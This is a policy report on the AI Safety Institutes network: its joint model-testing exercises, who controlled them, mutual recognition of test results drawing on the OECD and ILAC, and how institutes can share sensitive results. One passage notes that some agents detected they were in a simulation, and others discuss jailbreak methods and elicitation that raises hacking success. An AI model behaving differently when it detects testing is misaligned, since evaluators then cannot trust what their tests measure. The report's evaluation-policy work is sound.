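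In the cybersecurity strand, the United Kingdom, Australia and the EU's AI Office all tested two open models, E and F. They used Cybench's 40 tasks and 79 from another benchmark, Intercode, with ten attempts at each task. The exercise combined replicated and divided testing, since all three first ran a shared baseline to make sure that their set-ups agreed, and each then varied different settings.

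The choice of benchmark affected success far more than anything else the testers varied. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) produced almost no extra successes. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. A single attempt would therefore have been a poor guide to what either model could do on about half the benchmark.

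The two published accounts differ on one result. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures while Model F barely changed, and they attributed the difference to Model F's other settings, which limited randomness. UK AISI reports the reverse, with Model F doing worse and Model E barely changing. Seah and colleagues are probably right, because their fuller account explains the difference.

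Readers cannot test the two models themselves, because the Network did not name them. It has become less open over time about the models it tests. In the pilot, it named the model and published its scores. In February it named both models but did not say which scores belonged to which, and in July it named none. Withholding these details may have helped members focus on methods and avoid quarrels with developers, but it makes their results harder for outsiders to verify.

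### What remains useful

The models are now old, so these scores are a poor basis for choosing one. The findings on method remain more useful. Small choices can change a score by several points, and testers have to check automated judges in each language and adapt questions to local law and culture. Testing agents adds further problems. If a translator changes a name in a task but not in the tool the agent has to search, the agent will fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation.

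These lessons probably matter more as systems become more complicated. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from models to whole systems and then to groups of agents adds many sources of variation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### Time to publication, and the missing fourth exercise

| Exercise | First results | Full report | Delay between them |
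|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | The same document | None |
| Languages and cybersecurity | 10 February 2025 | June 2025 (languages only) | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Agents | 17 July 2025 | Later in 2025 | At most 24 weeks |

Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) dates the summary to February, and the links in Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* date the full language report to June. The European Commission dates the first results on agents to the Network's July meeting in Vancouver. The full report on agents has no exact date, but Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* places it in the same year.

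The pilot took at most about seven weeks from the first test to publication, which matches the median time between changes of the leading model. The February exercise produced a summary within twelve weeks of the pilot's report. Both times are respectable for a group of governments. The wait for details matters less when they are about method, but a delay of four or five months would have made the full reports nearly useless as warnings about a particular model.

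There seems to have been no fourth exercise. Sumaya Nur Adan and other researchers searched for published exercises up to October 2026 and found none, and UK AISI mentioned only further best-practice work when it described the Network's plans in July. Some members have continued testing in other groups. In January, Werner (2026) reported in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* that the two countries had finished a joint test of whether agents leak data during routine office work. Singapore also brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to look for data leaks in AI apps, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

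The Network as a whole has therefore gone 16 months without publishing a new joint test, after publishing three in its first eight months. Its members may have decided to write down what they had learned before testing again, which would be reasonable. But best-practice guidance on agents would be more convincing if several institutes had recently tested that guidance on the same agent.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

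In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to work out which institutes had real control over the exercises. Adan also co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed tiers of membership for the Network.

The 2026 study began with twelve African evaluation projects. In several of them, African participants supplied languages, data or tasks while organisations elsewhere controlled the computers and the models. The researchers rated how independently the African participants could work. Only two projects scored "high", and in both the African team controlled the design and the infrastructure. Teams that controlled only the design never scored above "partial". The researchers acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they define independence to include being able to run and repeat a test.

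The researchers then asked whether this pattern came from a shortage of resources in Africa or from how people organise shared tests. The Network was a useful comparison because most of its members are rich. The researchers made one record for each institute in each exercise, 29 in all, as the United States missed the agent exercise. Each record covers the institute's part in the design, whether it ran models, how it got access to them, and what credit it received.

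The table sums up the records. "Support" means that an institute translated, scored or analysed, but neither ran models nor added to the design.

| Institute | Pilot | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | Support |
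| United States | Led and ran models | Support | Absent |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models, added to design | Ran models, added to design |
| France | Not named | Added to design | Ran models, added to design |
| South Korea | Not named | Support | Ran models, added to design |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Support | Ran models |
| Kenya | Not named | Support | Added to design |
| Canada | Not named | Support | Support |

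In all eight cases where an institute led an exercise or a strand, it also ran models. Among the others, wealth does not fully explain which ones ran models. Canada has no record of running a model in any exercise, which puts it in much the same position as Kenya. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity tests on agents that others had designed.

Kenya had a larger part in designing the agent exercise than the February one. In February, its staff scored and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the agent exercise, they also wrote the ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, and helped analyse the cybersecurity logs. But Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform, with its own scoring guide. France, Korea and Australia also contributed to the design of the agent exercise and, unlike Kenya, all three ran models.

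Adan and colleagues distinguish between setting the rules of a test and adding content within rules that someone else has set. Suppose an agent begins a mobile-money scam and then stops to ask a question. Kenya's institute might think this behaviour deserves a separate category, because a fraudster could answer the question. The institute could write a task to bring out the behaviour, but testers would still score it using Singapore's guide.

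The study has important limits, most of which it acknowledges. The records come entirely from documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. "None recorded" could mean that an institute did nothing or that nobody wrote it down. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are effectively blank. Documents also cannot show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, or was happy to leave that to Singapore. The researchers plan to interview participants, which should help.

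The documents disagree about who led the agent exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as a leader. If Japan did lead, it would be an exception to the rule that leaders run the models, since there is no record that it ran any in this exercise. Japan's inclusion is probably a mistake, because Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the United Kingdom, and the Australian list matches the leaders of the February exercise.

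Running a model is also a lenient test of infrastructure authority, because an institute can run a model without controlling access to it. When Singapore tested a closed model, it presumably depended on the developer's service, just as a university team would. The study rates African teams that relied on companies' free credits as having partial infrastructure authority at most, because the companies could withdraw them. An institute that pays for its own access has more control, but the developer could still cut it off.

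According to the study, automated judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in the languages of the participants who had the least control. The February exercise fits this pattern poorly, because the judge's worst language then was Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. The judges may instead have had more trouble assessing agents in languages that were rare in their training data.

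The trend is also encouraging. Four of ten institutes ran models in the February exercise, and six of nine did so in July.

### One leader or several

The case for a single leader rests on speed and consistency. A leader can choose one set of prompts, fix a problem once and start without waiting for the slowest member. In the language strand, this gave members ten comparable sets of answers. Judging by the pilot, if ten institutes had each run one language with their own software, they might have spent weeks finding out which differences were real.

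However, people probably took longer to read the answers than institutes took to run the models. With 699 prompts, ten languages and two models, there were up to 14,000 answers. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 470 hours, and members already shared this work. Letting more institutes run models might therefore add little delay if they used the same software. The cybersecurity strands suggest that common software gives much of the consistency people want from a single leader.

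The strongest reason to share the work is that it catches mistakes. When the leader runs a test centrally, the people scoring the results may notice if many answers stop mid-sentence. But they are unlikely to notice if the leader used the wrong version of a model or a host that ran the model differently.

Members could get most of the benefit without each repeating the full test. The leader could run it, and every other institute could rerun 30 of its tasks on its own equipment. Thirty tasks are far too few for comparing average scores, but the institutes could compare the answers one by one and read the transcripts where they differed. Singapore's error in the pilot affected about 6% of answers. If a similar error were spread randomly, a sample of 30 would include at least one affected answer about 86% of the time, and several institutes would be checking.

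Sharing the work also builds capacity. An institute that has run models in a joint exercise can more easily test the next model by itself, or repeat another member's result before deciding whether to accept it. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build.

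Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for simple tests. If each of the 156 agent tasks used 20,000 tokens, testing one model in Kiswahili would take about 3 million tokens, costing from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars at typical commercial prices. The cybersecurity tests could cost much more. With 119 tasks, ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, one model could use nearly 3 billion tokens at a single setting. At a dollar per million tokens, that is about $3,000, and the institutes tried many settings.

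Trained staff are harder to find than a few thousand dollars. Adan and colleagues may put slightly too much weight on formal rights. They found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the language test, but Singapore put the data on a public website and both models were open. Kenya could have rerun the test without anyone's permission if it had people with the time and skill. Permission matters much more for closed models, and most of all for unreleased ones.

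Requiring every institute to run models in every exercise would be wasteful. Canada may have sensibly decided that its Farsi and Cantonese specialists were the best help it could offer. A reasonable rule would be to offer every participant the access and software to run its own part, and to record in the report whether it accepted. This record would also answer the question Adan and colleagues could not settle from the documents.

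### Testing without the United States

The United States led the pilot, gave input on the cybersecurity analysis in February 2025, and had no recorded part in the agent exercise. The change of administration in January 2025 is an obvious possible reason for its shrinking role, but there seems to be no public explanation.

The American member did not take part, which shows that the Network can organise a large exercise without it. The other nine members used six models in the main tests alone, including those that acted as judges, and produced a more detailed report than either of the earlier exercises had. Having two experienced leaders, Singapore and the United Kingdom, must have helped.

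It does not show that the United States had left the Network or stopped working on evaluation, since NIST's institute hosted the San Diego meeting that December. In the agent exercise, the other members also used a version of Cybench, and accompanying agents, that the American institute had built and published. The institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

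The exercise is also weak evidence about cases where access is harder to get. None of the published accounts mentions a model that the public could not already use, so the nine institutes did not need Washington's help to get access. They can need it for an unreleased American model, as this autumn's dispute over Mythos 5.1 shows.

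## Accepting another institute's test results

Joint exercises take a lot of staff time, so members may sometimes prefer to let one institute test a model and rely on what it finds. Under *mutual recognition*, each member agrees to accept another's test result without repeating the test. *Safer together* suggests that the Network could adopt this arrangement, so that a test by one institute would be credible to all the others. Institutes would save resources, and developers would face lower costs and less bureaucracy.

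### What members would be agreeing to

Institutes that test a model jointly see how the others test, whereas under mutual recognition one of the ten might run the test and the other nine see only its report. Common standards specify how to test, but an institute can follow the same standard as another and still insist on running the test itself.

Members can also accept a measurement without agreeing on whether the model is safe. If the British institute finds that a model completes 55% of a set of hacking tasks, one government might require extra safeguards at 50% and another only at 70%, but both can accept the figure. CSIS compares this to sharing a measuring stick, on which governments would choose different points according to how much risk they tolerate, as they do for cars and aircraft. CSIS worries that a developer could otherwise have to prove that its product is safe by ten different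 metrics in ten jurisdictions.

The OECD's system for chemicals makes the same distinction. A government cannot ask for a repeat of a qualifying study from another country. However, it interprets the results for itself and can still keep the product off its market (OECD, 2015).

### Whether one test can serve ten institutes

The argument for relying on a single test has five premises:

1. The tester used the protocol that the receiving institute would have used.
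2. The tester was competent to run it.
3. The tester had adequate access to the model.
4. The result still holds for the version people now use.
5. The result answers the receiving country's question.

If the five premises were independent, an institute that was 90% sure of each would be only 59% sure that all five were true. They probably aren't independent, since a careful tester is likely to get several of them right, but a weakness in any one can make the result unusable.

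Two institutes can follow the same written protocol and still get different scores, because a protocol rarely settles everything. In the Network's pilot, answer limits and answer-extraction software lowered one institute's score by about six points. A receiving institute could also object that it would have found a better prompt. The best way to answer that objection is to let it check the tester's work. The Network's best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tells evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded and the exact version of their code. With those records, another institute can see how hard the tester searched and rerun a few tasks. "The same protocol" should therefore mean the same scoring rules and a similar effort to find good prompts.

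Nobody currently inspects the institutes for *competence*, and reputation is a poor substitute. Singapore's institute, one of the Network's most experienced testers, made the error in the pilot. An institute can also be excellent at testing in several languages but weak in biology. A competent tester can still make mistakes, but it has to look for them, for example by reading transcripts and comparing automated scores with human ones, and outsiders can check whether it does.

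*Access* is a problem if an institute tests a model through the public service, with safeguards on, and the model refuses most of the questions. The low score shows that the safeguards worked, but it is poor evidence of what the model could do for someone who got round them. The institute may also have used a provider that runs a weaker copy of the model. Limited access matters much less if the model completes a dangerous task without looking up the answer online, because better access would not undo that finding. Members can therefore accept evidence that a model *can* do something more readily than evidence that it can't.

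The premise about the current version is the hardest to defend. A chemical stays the same from year to year, but a developer can change a model, its filters or its tools in an afternoon. Providers can also change how they run a model in ways that barely show up in average scores. Even an unchanged model may do better when users let it spend more tokens on a task. But many updates are small, and an institute can rerun a sample of tasks to check whether the results have changed. A sensible agreement would tie each result to a named version and let it lapse after, say, six months or a major change, unless someone had rerun a sample.

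Finally, countries ask different questions. Britain may want to know whether a model helps a skilled hacker, while Kenya wants to know whether a fraudster could use it in Swahili to empty mobile-money accounts. A test in English cannot answer Kenya's question, because safeguards varied so much by language in the joint exercises. But Kenya can accept the English result for what it covers and spend its own time testing in Swahili. The chemicals system also lets governments require more tests whenever they need more information for a decision.

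Even if all five premises are true, repeating a test can catch a mistake nobody thought of. Suppose a careful test has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous capability. If two institutes test independently, the chance that both miss it is one in a hundred. If the second accepts the first's result, the chance stays at one in ten, and all ten governments may share the mistake. Real institutes use similar methods, so a second test helps less than this. For the most serious risks, it is probably still worth paying for.

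*Safer together* warns that relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could be very damaging if diplomatic tensions ended the cooperation. This autumn's dispute over Mythos 5.1 makes such a break easy to imagine. At least two institutes, in different countries, should therefore be able to run each critical test.

### Two institutes with different scores

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes each test the same model on 100 hacking tasks. They draw separate sets at random from one large pool, so the sets should be about equally hard. The model completes 40% of Canada's tasks and 55% of Japan's.

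The standard error of the difference is √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 0.07, so the gap of 0.15 is about 2.1 standard errors. If the two set-ups were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur only about 3% of the time, which makes chance an unlikely but possible explanation. If all ten institutes tested the model this way, there would be 45 pairs of scores, and on average one or two pairs would differ this much by chance alone.

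Other members should not accept either figure until the two institutes have checked for differences in elicitation. Canada may have stopped each attempt after 500,000 tokens, while Japan allowed 2 million. Or Canada's prompt may not have mentioned a tool that the model needed. The institutes can find out by comparing their settings and reading the transcripts of failed attempts.

The two institutes can also swap tasks. If Canada's set-up still scores about 40% on Japan's tasks, and Japan's scores about 55% on Canada's, the difference in set-ups explains the gap. If Canada's set-up instead scores about 55% on Japan's tasks, and Japan's about 40% on Canada's, Japan happened to draw an easier set of tasks.

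If Canada raises its token limit and its score rises to 53%, other members can accept a figure in the mid-fifties as an estimate of what the model can do with a generous budget. Canada's original 40% may be a better estimate of what the model can do for users with little money. Averaging that 40% with Japan's 55% would give 47.5%, which does not describe the model under either budget. The choice of figure could affect policy, because a government that requires extra safeguards at 50% would have acted on Japan's score but not on Canada's first one.

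Similar scores on a small test are weak evidence that two institutes' set-ups are equivalent. If each institute runs 100 tasks, a real difference of five points between the set-ups would usually go unnoticed. Each would need to run about 800 tasks for a five-point gap to equal two standard errors.

### The EU's requirements for a good test

A recognition agreement could use some conditions that the European Union has already written. In July 2025, the EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

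A test has *internal validity* if its result is not due to a flaw in the method. It has *external validity* if the result also holds outside the test, in the conditions people care about. It is *reproducible* if somebody else can use the same data, code and settings and get a consistent result.

Reproducibility is not enough for acceptance. Canada's 40% could be reproducible, since anyone who copied its token limit would get roughly the same score, but it would be a misleading measure of the model's best performance. A test can also meet all three requirements but cover a version that the developer has since replaced, so members would need to add a rule about dates.

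The Code applies to developers that sign it, not to institutes, so a Japanese government test does not have to meet its requirements. But the AI Office could more easily compare such a test with a developer's own evidence if both met the same requirements. The other members could also adopt these requirements instead of negotiating new ones.

### How older systems secure trust

The OECD set up its *Mutual Acceptance of Data* system partly because some governments discovered in the 1970s that laboratories had submitted fraudulent safety studies. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) required members to accept each other's data if the laboratory had followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice. The principles cover matters such as staff responsibilities, written procedures and the storage of raw data.

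National inspectors visit laboratories and audit studies, comparing the raw data with the final report. About every ten years, two or three inspectors from other countries visit each national programme and watch it carry out a full inspection. These visits check the national inspectors, so no country has to inspect every foreign laboratory.

If inspectors find small faults, the laboratory has to correct them. For serious ones, the OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995) lets national authorities publish the faults, advise regulators to reject a study, remove the laboratory from the programme or go to court. Laboratories can appeal.

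RQA, a British association for research quality professionals, describes a case in which somebody copied a British laboratory's report templates, inserted data and passed the reports off as the laboratory's own. An organisation outside the United Kingdom had submitted the reports, so British authorities had no jurisdiction. But all the countries in the system received a warning about the data, so that they could reject it if it appeared in another submission.

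This took a long time to build. According to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*, the OECD began working on chemicals in 1971, its members agreed to accept each other's data in 1981, and a further decision in 1989 required national compliance programmes. Countries outside the OECD could join from 1997.

The OECD estimates that its chemicals programme saves governments and industry a net €309 million a year. About two thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides, and the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* gives the calculation. Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year, each of which needs €21.5 million of tests, and sell them in an average of 3.5 regions. The OECD assumes that, without its programme, each of the 2.5 additional regions would reject 35% of the data. The saving on pesticides is therefore 11 × €21.5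 million × 2.5 × 0.35, or about €207 million a year.

The 35% is an estimate based on industry surveys, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. The OECD calls it conservative, because countries might well refuse more data if their methods differed. But if they refused only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million, which is still far more than the programme's cost of about €8 million a year.

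The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) built a broader system for laboratories of many kinds. A national accreditation body checks laboratories against international standards, and experienced staff from other accreditation bodies check that body. According to ILAC, these peers visit the body's office and watch its assessors at work. The OECD's *ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*, which ILAC's own secretariat filled in, gives the interval between evaluations as four years or less. An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw the accreditation of a laboratory that fails, and can lose its own place in the arrangement.

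ILAC dates from 1977, but 36 accreditation bodies from 28 economies signed the arrangement only in November 2000, according to Quality Magazine's *Lab Accreditors Reach International Agreement*. The arrangement took four years to design. It has since grown, and ILAC reports that by 2023 its signatories had accredited more than 93,000 laboratories. ILAC's secretariat says the main challenge is relying on volunteers for the evaluations.

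There seems to be no overall estimate of ILAC's savings, but one user has described a benefit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires laboratories that test products for its ENERGY STAR label to have accreditation from an ILAC signatory. An EPA official told ASTM International, a standards organisation, that the agency "didn't have to develop and implement" its own set of rules.

The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets one audit of a manufacturer serve the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. Private auditing organisations visit the manufacturer and check how it controls the quality of its products. The regulators assess these organisations, partly by watching them work, and can withdraw recognition from one that performs badly. Planning began in 2012, a pilot started in 2014 and the full programme started in 2017. The regulators don't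 seem to have published an estimate of savings like the OECD's.

The programme deals with differences between national requirements by auditing a common core plus the particular requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells. But auditors examine the manufacturer's procedures and do not test the device, so the programme is a closer model for inspecting an AI developer than for accepting another institute's test results.

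### What would work for AI models

All three systems let governments share evidence and decide for themselves what to do about it, and the Network could easily copy this.

The Network could also copy the inspection of testers, although ten years between visits is far too long for institutes that are only a few years old. Visiting each of ten institutes every two years would require five visits a year. If two people from other institutes spent three days on each visit, this would take 30 working days a year, plus preparation. The visitors could watch a test and trace one old result back to its logs. Since ILAC struggles with its reliance on volunteers, members should commit this time in advance.

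The Network should recognise an institute's results for particular kinds of test. Under the OECD's system, countries have to accept another country's pesticide data only if that country's inspection programme covers pesticides. The Network could accept an institute's cybersecurity results before its biology results. ILAC's signatories must tell each other when key senior staff change. A similar rule would be valuable among AI institutes, because an institute could lose a three-person biology team within a month.

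New institutes could join in steps, as countries do in the OECD's system. A country entering that system first agrees to accept other countries' data, though they need not yet accept its data. Its officials attend training and observe inspections abroad, and it becomes a full participant after passing an inspection itself. Seven countries outside the OECD, including Singapore, have full status. The arrangement would be unequal at first, but a new AI institute would get usable results from the start and learn how others test.

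The older systems change too slowly for AI. The OECD lists 32 sets of amendments to its test guidelines between 1983 and 2019, a little under one a year, while the leading AI model changes about seven times a year. In 2018 the OECD's governing council let a technical committee amend the guidelines without the council's approval. The Network should delegate in the same way from the start. Its members could agree once on the rules for recognising each other's results and leave the list of tests to a working group.

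The OECD's ban on asking for a repeat would also be a mistake for AI. The ban makes sense for chemicals, where repeating tests can cost a company millions and use many animals. Most AI evaluations are much cheaper, and the institutes usually run them themselves. An institute that doubts a result should be free to repeat the test and publish both scores. The lower cost also means that recognition would mainly save the Network staff time, and far less money than the OECD's €309 million a year.

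There seems to be no public case of an institute formally accepting another's result in place of its own test. When the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, both ran tests.

One reason may be that most institutes have little use for formal acceptance. Chemicals regulators require safety data before they approve many products, so a foreign study can replace a domestic one. Most AI institutes do not approve models, so accepting a partner's results would only free staff for other work. The AI Office is the main exception because it enforces rules. Institutes may already rely on each other informally, for instance by dropping a planned test after reading a partner's report, but outsiders would not know.

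The easiest first step would be for each institute to list in its published evaluations the outside results it relied on and the tests it skipped because of them. This would not require a treaty, but it would work only for results that the other institute was free to share.

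## What institutes can share and through which channels

Whether an institute may share a result depends partly on who else has a claim to it. If the British institute tests an unreleased American model, the developer will want the result kept confidential until launch. Some material is also dangerous in itself, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to break into a hospital's network. But much of what institutes know is harmless and belongs to them, and they could send it to all nine partners immediately.

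### Sorting information by risk

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers a way to tell these cases apart. She wrote it for the British and American institutes, which had the closest ties to leading developers. An institute first checks that sharing would do some good, for example by building trust or helping partners work faster. It then asks two questions about the risk:

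1. Is the information proprietary, meaning that it belongs to a company that wants to keep it secret?
2. If it leaked, could it help somebody build more capable AI or harm national security?

If both answers are no, the institute shares the information with the Network. If either answer is yes, the institute withholds it from the Network for now, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case.

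| Class | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from setting up an institute | Share with the Network |
| Grey area | Unfinished research, forecasts of future capabilities, detailed evaluation methods, test results once the model is out | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before the model is out, pre-deployment access, reports of cyberattacks on developers, model weights | Keep from the Network |

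Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, so hardly anyone would propose sharing them among ten governments. At the other end of the table, institutes can share most of the "no brainers" with little help from a network. Britain has already published its testing software, and an institute can put its standards on a website. The difficult decisions are mostly in the grey area, which includes nearly all results on released models.

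A weakness of the framework is that it considers the benefits of sharing only at the start, as a condition for asking the two questions. A pre-release result that reveals a grave danger is still proprietary, so the institute would withhold it from the Network however much the other governments would benefit. The framework therefore needs a separate rule for urgent warnings.

Thurnherr expects her framework to need frequent changes, partly because the two institutes might lose their information advantage. Britain lost some of it for a few weeks this autumn. She also thinks her categories are too broad, and the next two cases suggest she is right.

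### Two borderline cases

Suppose the Japanese institute writes instructions that raise a public model's success rate on hacking tasks from 40% to 60%. The instructions are not proprietary, since the institute wrote them itself and anyone can use the model. But they fall in the grey area because they might help a criminal if they leaked.

Japan can share some details widely and restrict others. It could tell all nine partners how large the improvement was and roughly how it achieved it, which would warn them that their own scores may be too low. It could send the exact instructions only to institutes that test hacking and can store them safely. If the instructions turned out to work against real companies' systems, the answer to the second question would become yes, and Japan should keep them out of general circulation.

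In the other case, the British institute finds that an unreleased model completes 55% of the hacking tasks. A week before release, that result is clearly proprietary because it would show competitors how good the new model is, but a week after release they can test the model themselves.

However, the developer may have given the institute a version without safeguards, which outsiders cannot test. Thurnherr also warns that leaked results can point rivals towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. Both answers are then unclear, and the number has moved from "high trust" to the grey area in two weeks. An institute that labels a document "confidential" should therefore add the date when it will review the label.

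### Openness by default

In their 2024 mission statement, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes said they might share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". The Network did not define the phrase, so each member decides for itself what to share, and no partner can show that another member broke a promise. Thurnherr's questions would make the phrase more specific. A member that withheld a result would at least have to tell its partners which question was the reason.

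In a post on ISED's website, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default and withhold only selected details: dangerous data sets, insights from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and test questions that might end up in a model's training data. They should also fit the level of detail to the reader. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can get more, and the developer may need everything to fix a fault.

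The two approaches differ most over jailbreaks. The Canadian institute lists the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive documented jailbreak methods. Thurnherr leaves detailed evaluation methods in the grey area because a leak could help malicious users. Canada may find openness easier to recommend because its institute probably receives more sensitive material from partners than it supplies. But Canada also has a domestic developer to consider, Cohere, with which it has signed a memorandum, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

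Canada's point about training data exposes a gap in Thurnherr's framework. A set of test questions in Swahili about mobile-money fraud may be neither proprietary nor dangerous, so an institute applying her two questions could share it freely. But if the test questions reached the internet, developers could train on them, perhaps by accident, and the test would stop measuring anything useful. The Canadian institute suggests that Network members keep such test questions from the public. They could do so more reliably by adding a third question to Thurnherr's list, on whether the information would lose its value if it leaked.

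### Forty-five links or ten

Ten institutes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If every pair negotiates its own confidentiality agreement and sets up its own secure connection, the Network needs 45 of each. With a central clearing house, each institute needs only one connection, for a total of ten. An eleventh member would need ten new agreements under the bilateral system but only one with a clearing house.

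The problem is slightly smaller than the number 45 suggests, because some pairs will rarely have secrets to share. Bilateral work also suits members that already know each other well. In July 2025, the Canadian and British institutes signed a $1 million partnership to fund research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Adan and colleagues thought in 2024 that institutes could share a lot informally and through bilateral agreements. A purely bilateral system is hardest on small institutes, which depend on larger partners remembering to keep them informed.

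Adan and colleagues suggested a clearing house for a more developed Network. They compared its role to that of FATF, which helps financial intelligence units exchange information securely. These units are national offices that receive and analyse banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

The Egmont Group, rather than FATF, is the useful comparison for a secure information system. FATF sets the standards, including the definition of a financial intelligence unit. Egmont is a separate network of these units, founded in 1995, and now has 182 members. Under the charter of the Egmont Group (2025), the members jointly own the Egmont Secure Web and a secretariat runs it from day to day. In earlier years, the American unit maintained the system on behalf of the others. An AI network could likewise let one institute run its hub at first.

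The Egmont Group needs a hub much more than ten AI institutes do. Its 182 members form 16,471 pairs, and most pairs exchange little information. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange*, members made 22,538 exchanges in 2017. The group had 164 members when the article appeared, or 13,366 pairs, so each pair averaged roughly two exchanges that year, too few to justify building a secure connection between every two countries.

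A hub also creates a new place to attack. If each of the 45 pairs of institutes exchanged ten confidential documents a year, there would be 450 in total. An attacker who broke into one institute's system would get the 90 documents from its nine links, a fifth of the total, while one who broke into a hub that stored everything would get all 450. Every member would then have to explain the loss to its developers at once. Specialists might guard the hub better than the weakest institute guards its own files, but the hub would also attract more skilled attackers.

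The hub can limit the damage from a theft by holding as little as possible. If institutes encrypt every file so that only the addressee can open it, a thief learns who wrote to whom but cannot read the contents. The hub's own staff cannot read them either, so they would not notice, for example, that the Korean and Canadian institutes were planning the same test.

A catalogue might be a good compromise. Each institute would list the released models it had tested and the capabilities it had tested for, and share the full reports only when a partner asked. This would prevent a lot of duplicated work. Entries on unreleased models would have to wait until the models were released, since even a title can reveal that a model exists.

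*Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations* (Geelhoed and Hoving, 2021) describes FCInet, a system in which financial investigation units send each other filters instead of files. The filter lets the receiving unit check which people appear in both sets of records without getting a readable list of everyone else. AI institutes could use something similar to find out whether their private test questions overlap. It would work poorly for jailbreaks, because the same trick can be worded in hundreds of ways.

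### Different readers for different documents

Under tiered access, a hub stores or forwards documents at several levels, and whoever supplies a document chooses who can read it. Membership tiers are separate and also determine who votes. Three access levels would probably be enough for ten institutes.

| Level | Example | When more institutes can read it |
|---|---|---|
| All members | A score on a public model, with the settings | Already open to all ten |
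| Named institutes | Instructions that make a model better at hacking | When the supplier agrees |
| One partner | A result on an unreleased model | At release, unless the supplier objects |

The main danger is that suppliers will put everything at the most restrictive level. A leak can end an official's career, but few people will ever find out that the official failed to send a useful document. Automatic dates help because they make it more work to keep something restricted than to open it. Under the rule in the last row, a result would open automatically unless the British official wrote to partners to keep it closed after release.

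Members also need a basis for choosing the named institutes. Adan and colleagues suggest that only institutes with existing intelligence-sharing relationships and suitable security should exchange methods for evaluating national security risks. Among the Network's members, the obvious candidates are Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together with New Zealand form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

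This group would be convenient because its members already have secure systems and staff with security clearances, but its membership is a poor match for testing skill. It would include Canada, which has no record of running a model in any of the three joint testing exercises, and exclude Singapore, which helped lead all of them, along with France and Japan. Some classified material will have to stay within the alliance whatever the Network prefers. Members could share the rest with any institute that tests the relevant subject and passes a security check.

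### Originator control

The supplier of a document usually wants a say in where it goes after it reaches a partner. Under originator control, the recipient may pass information on only with the supplier's consent. A guide from the Egmont Group (2025) calls this the third-party rule.

Without such a rule, institutes that supply information would have to trust their partners' partners as well. The American institute might be willing to tell its British counterpart about a weakness in a model, but hesitate if the British could send the details to anyone they liked. The rule therefore encourages institutes to share more information, but slows its spread to other partners.

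The delay grows when a document has several sources. Say the British institute wants to send Kenya a report that draws on material from four partners. If each partner takes a week on average to reply, with a few replies arriving much later, Britain will wait about two weeks for the slowest. If each has a 90% chance of agreeing, all four will agree only about 66% of the time. Britain can remove the parts that partners refuse to share, but it must then check that the remaining text doesn't reveal them.

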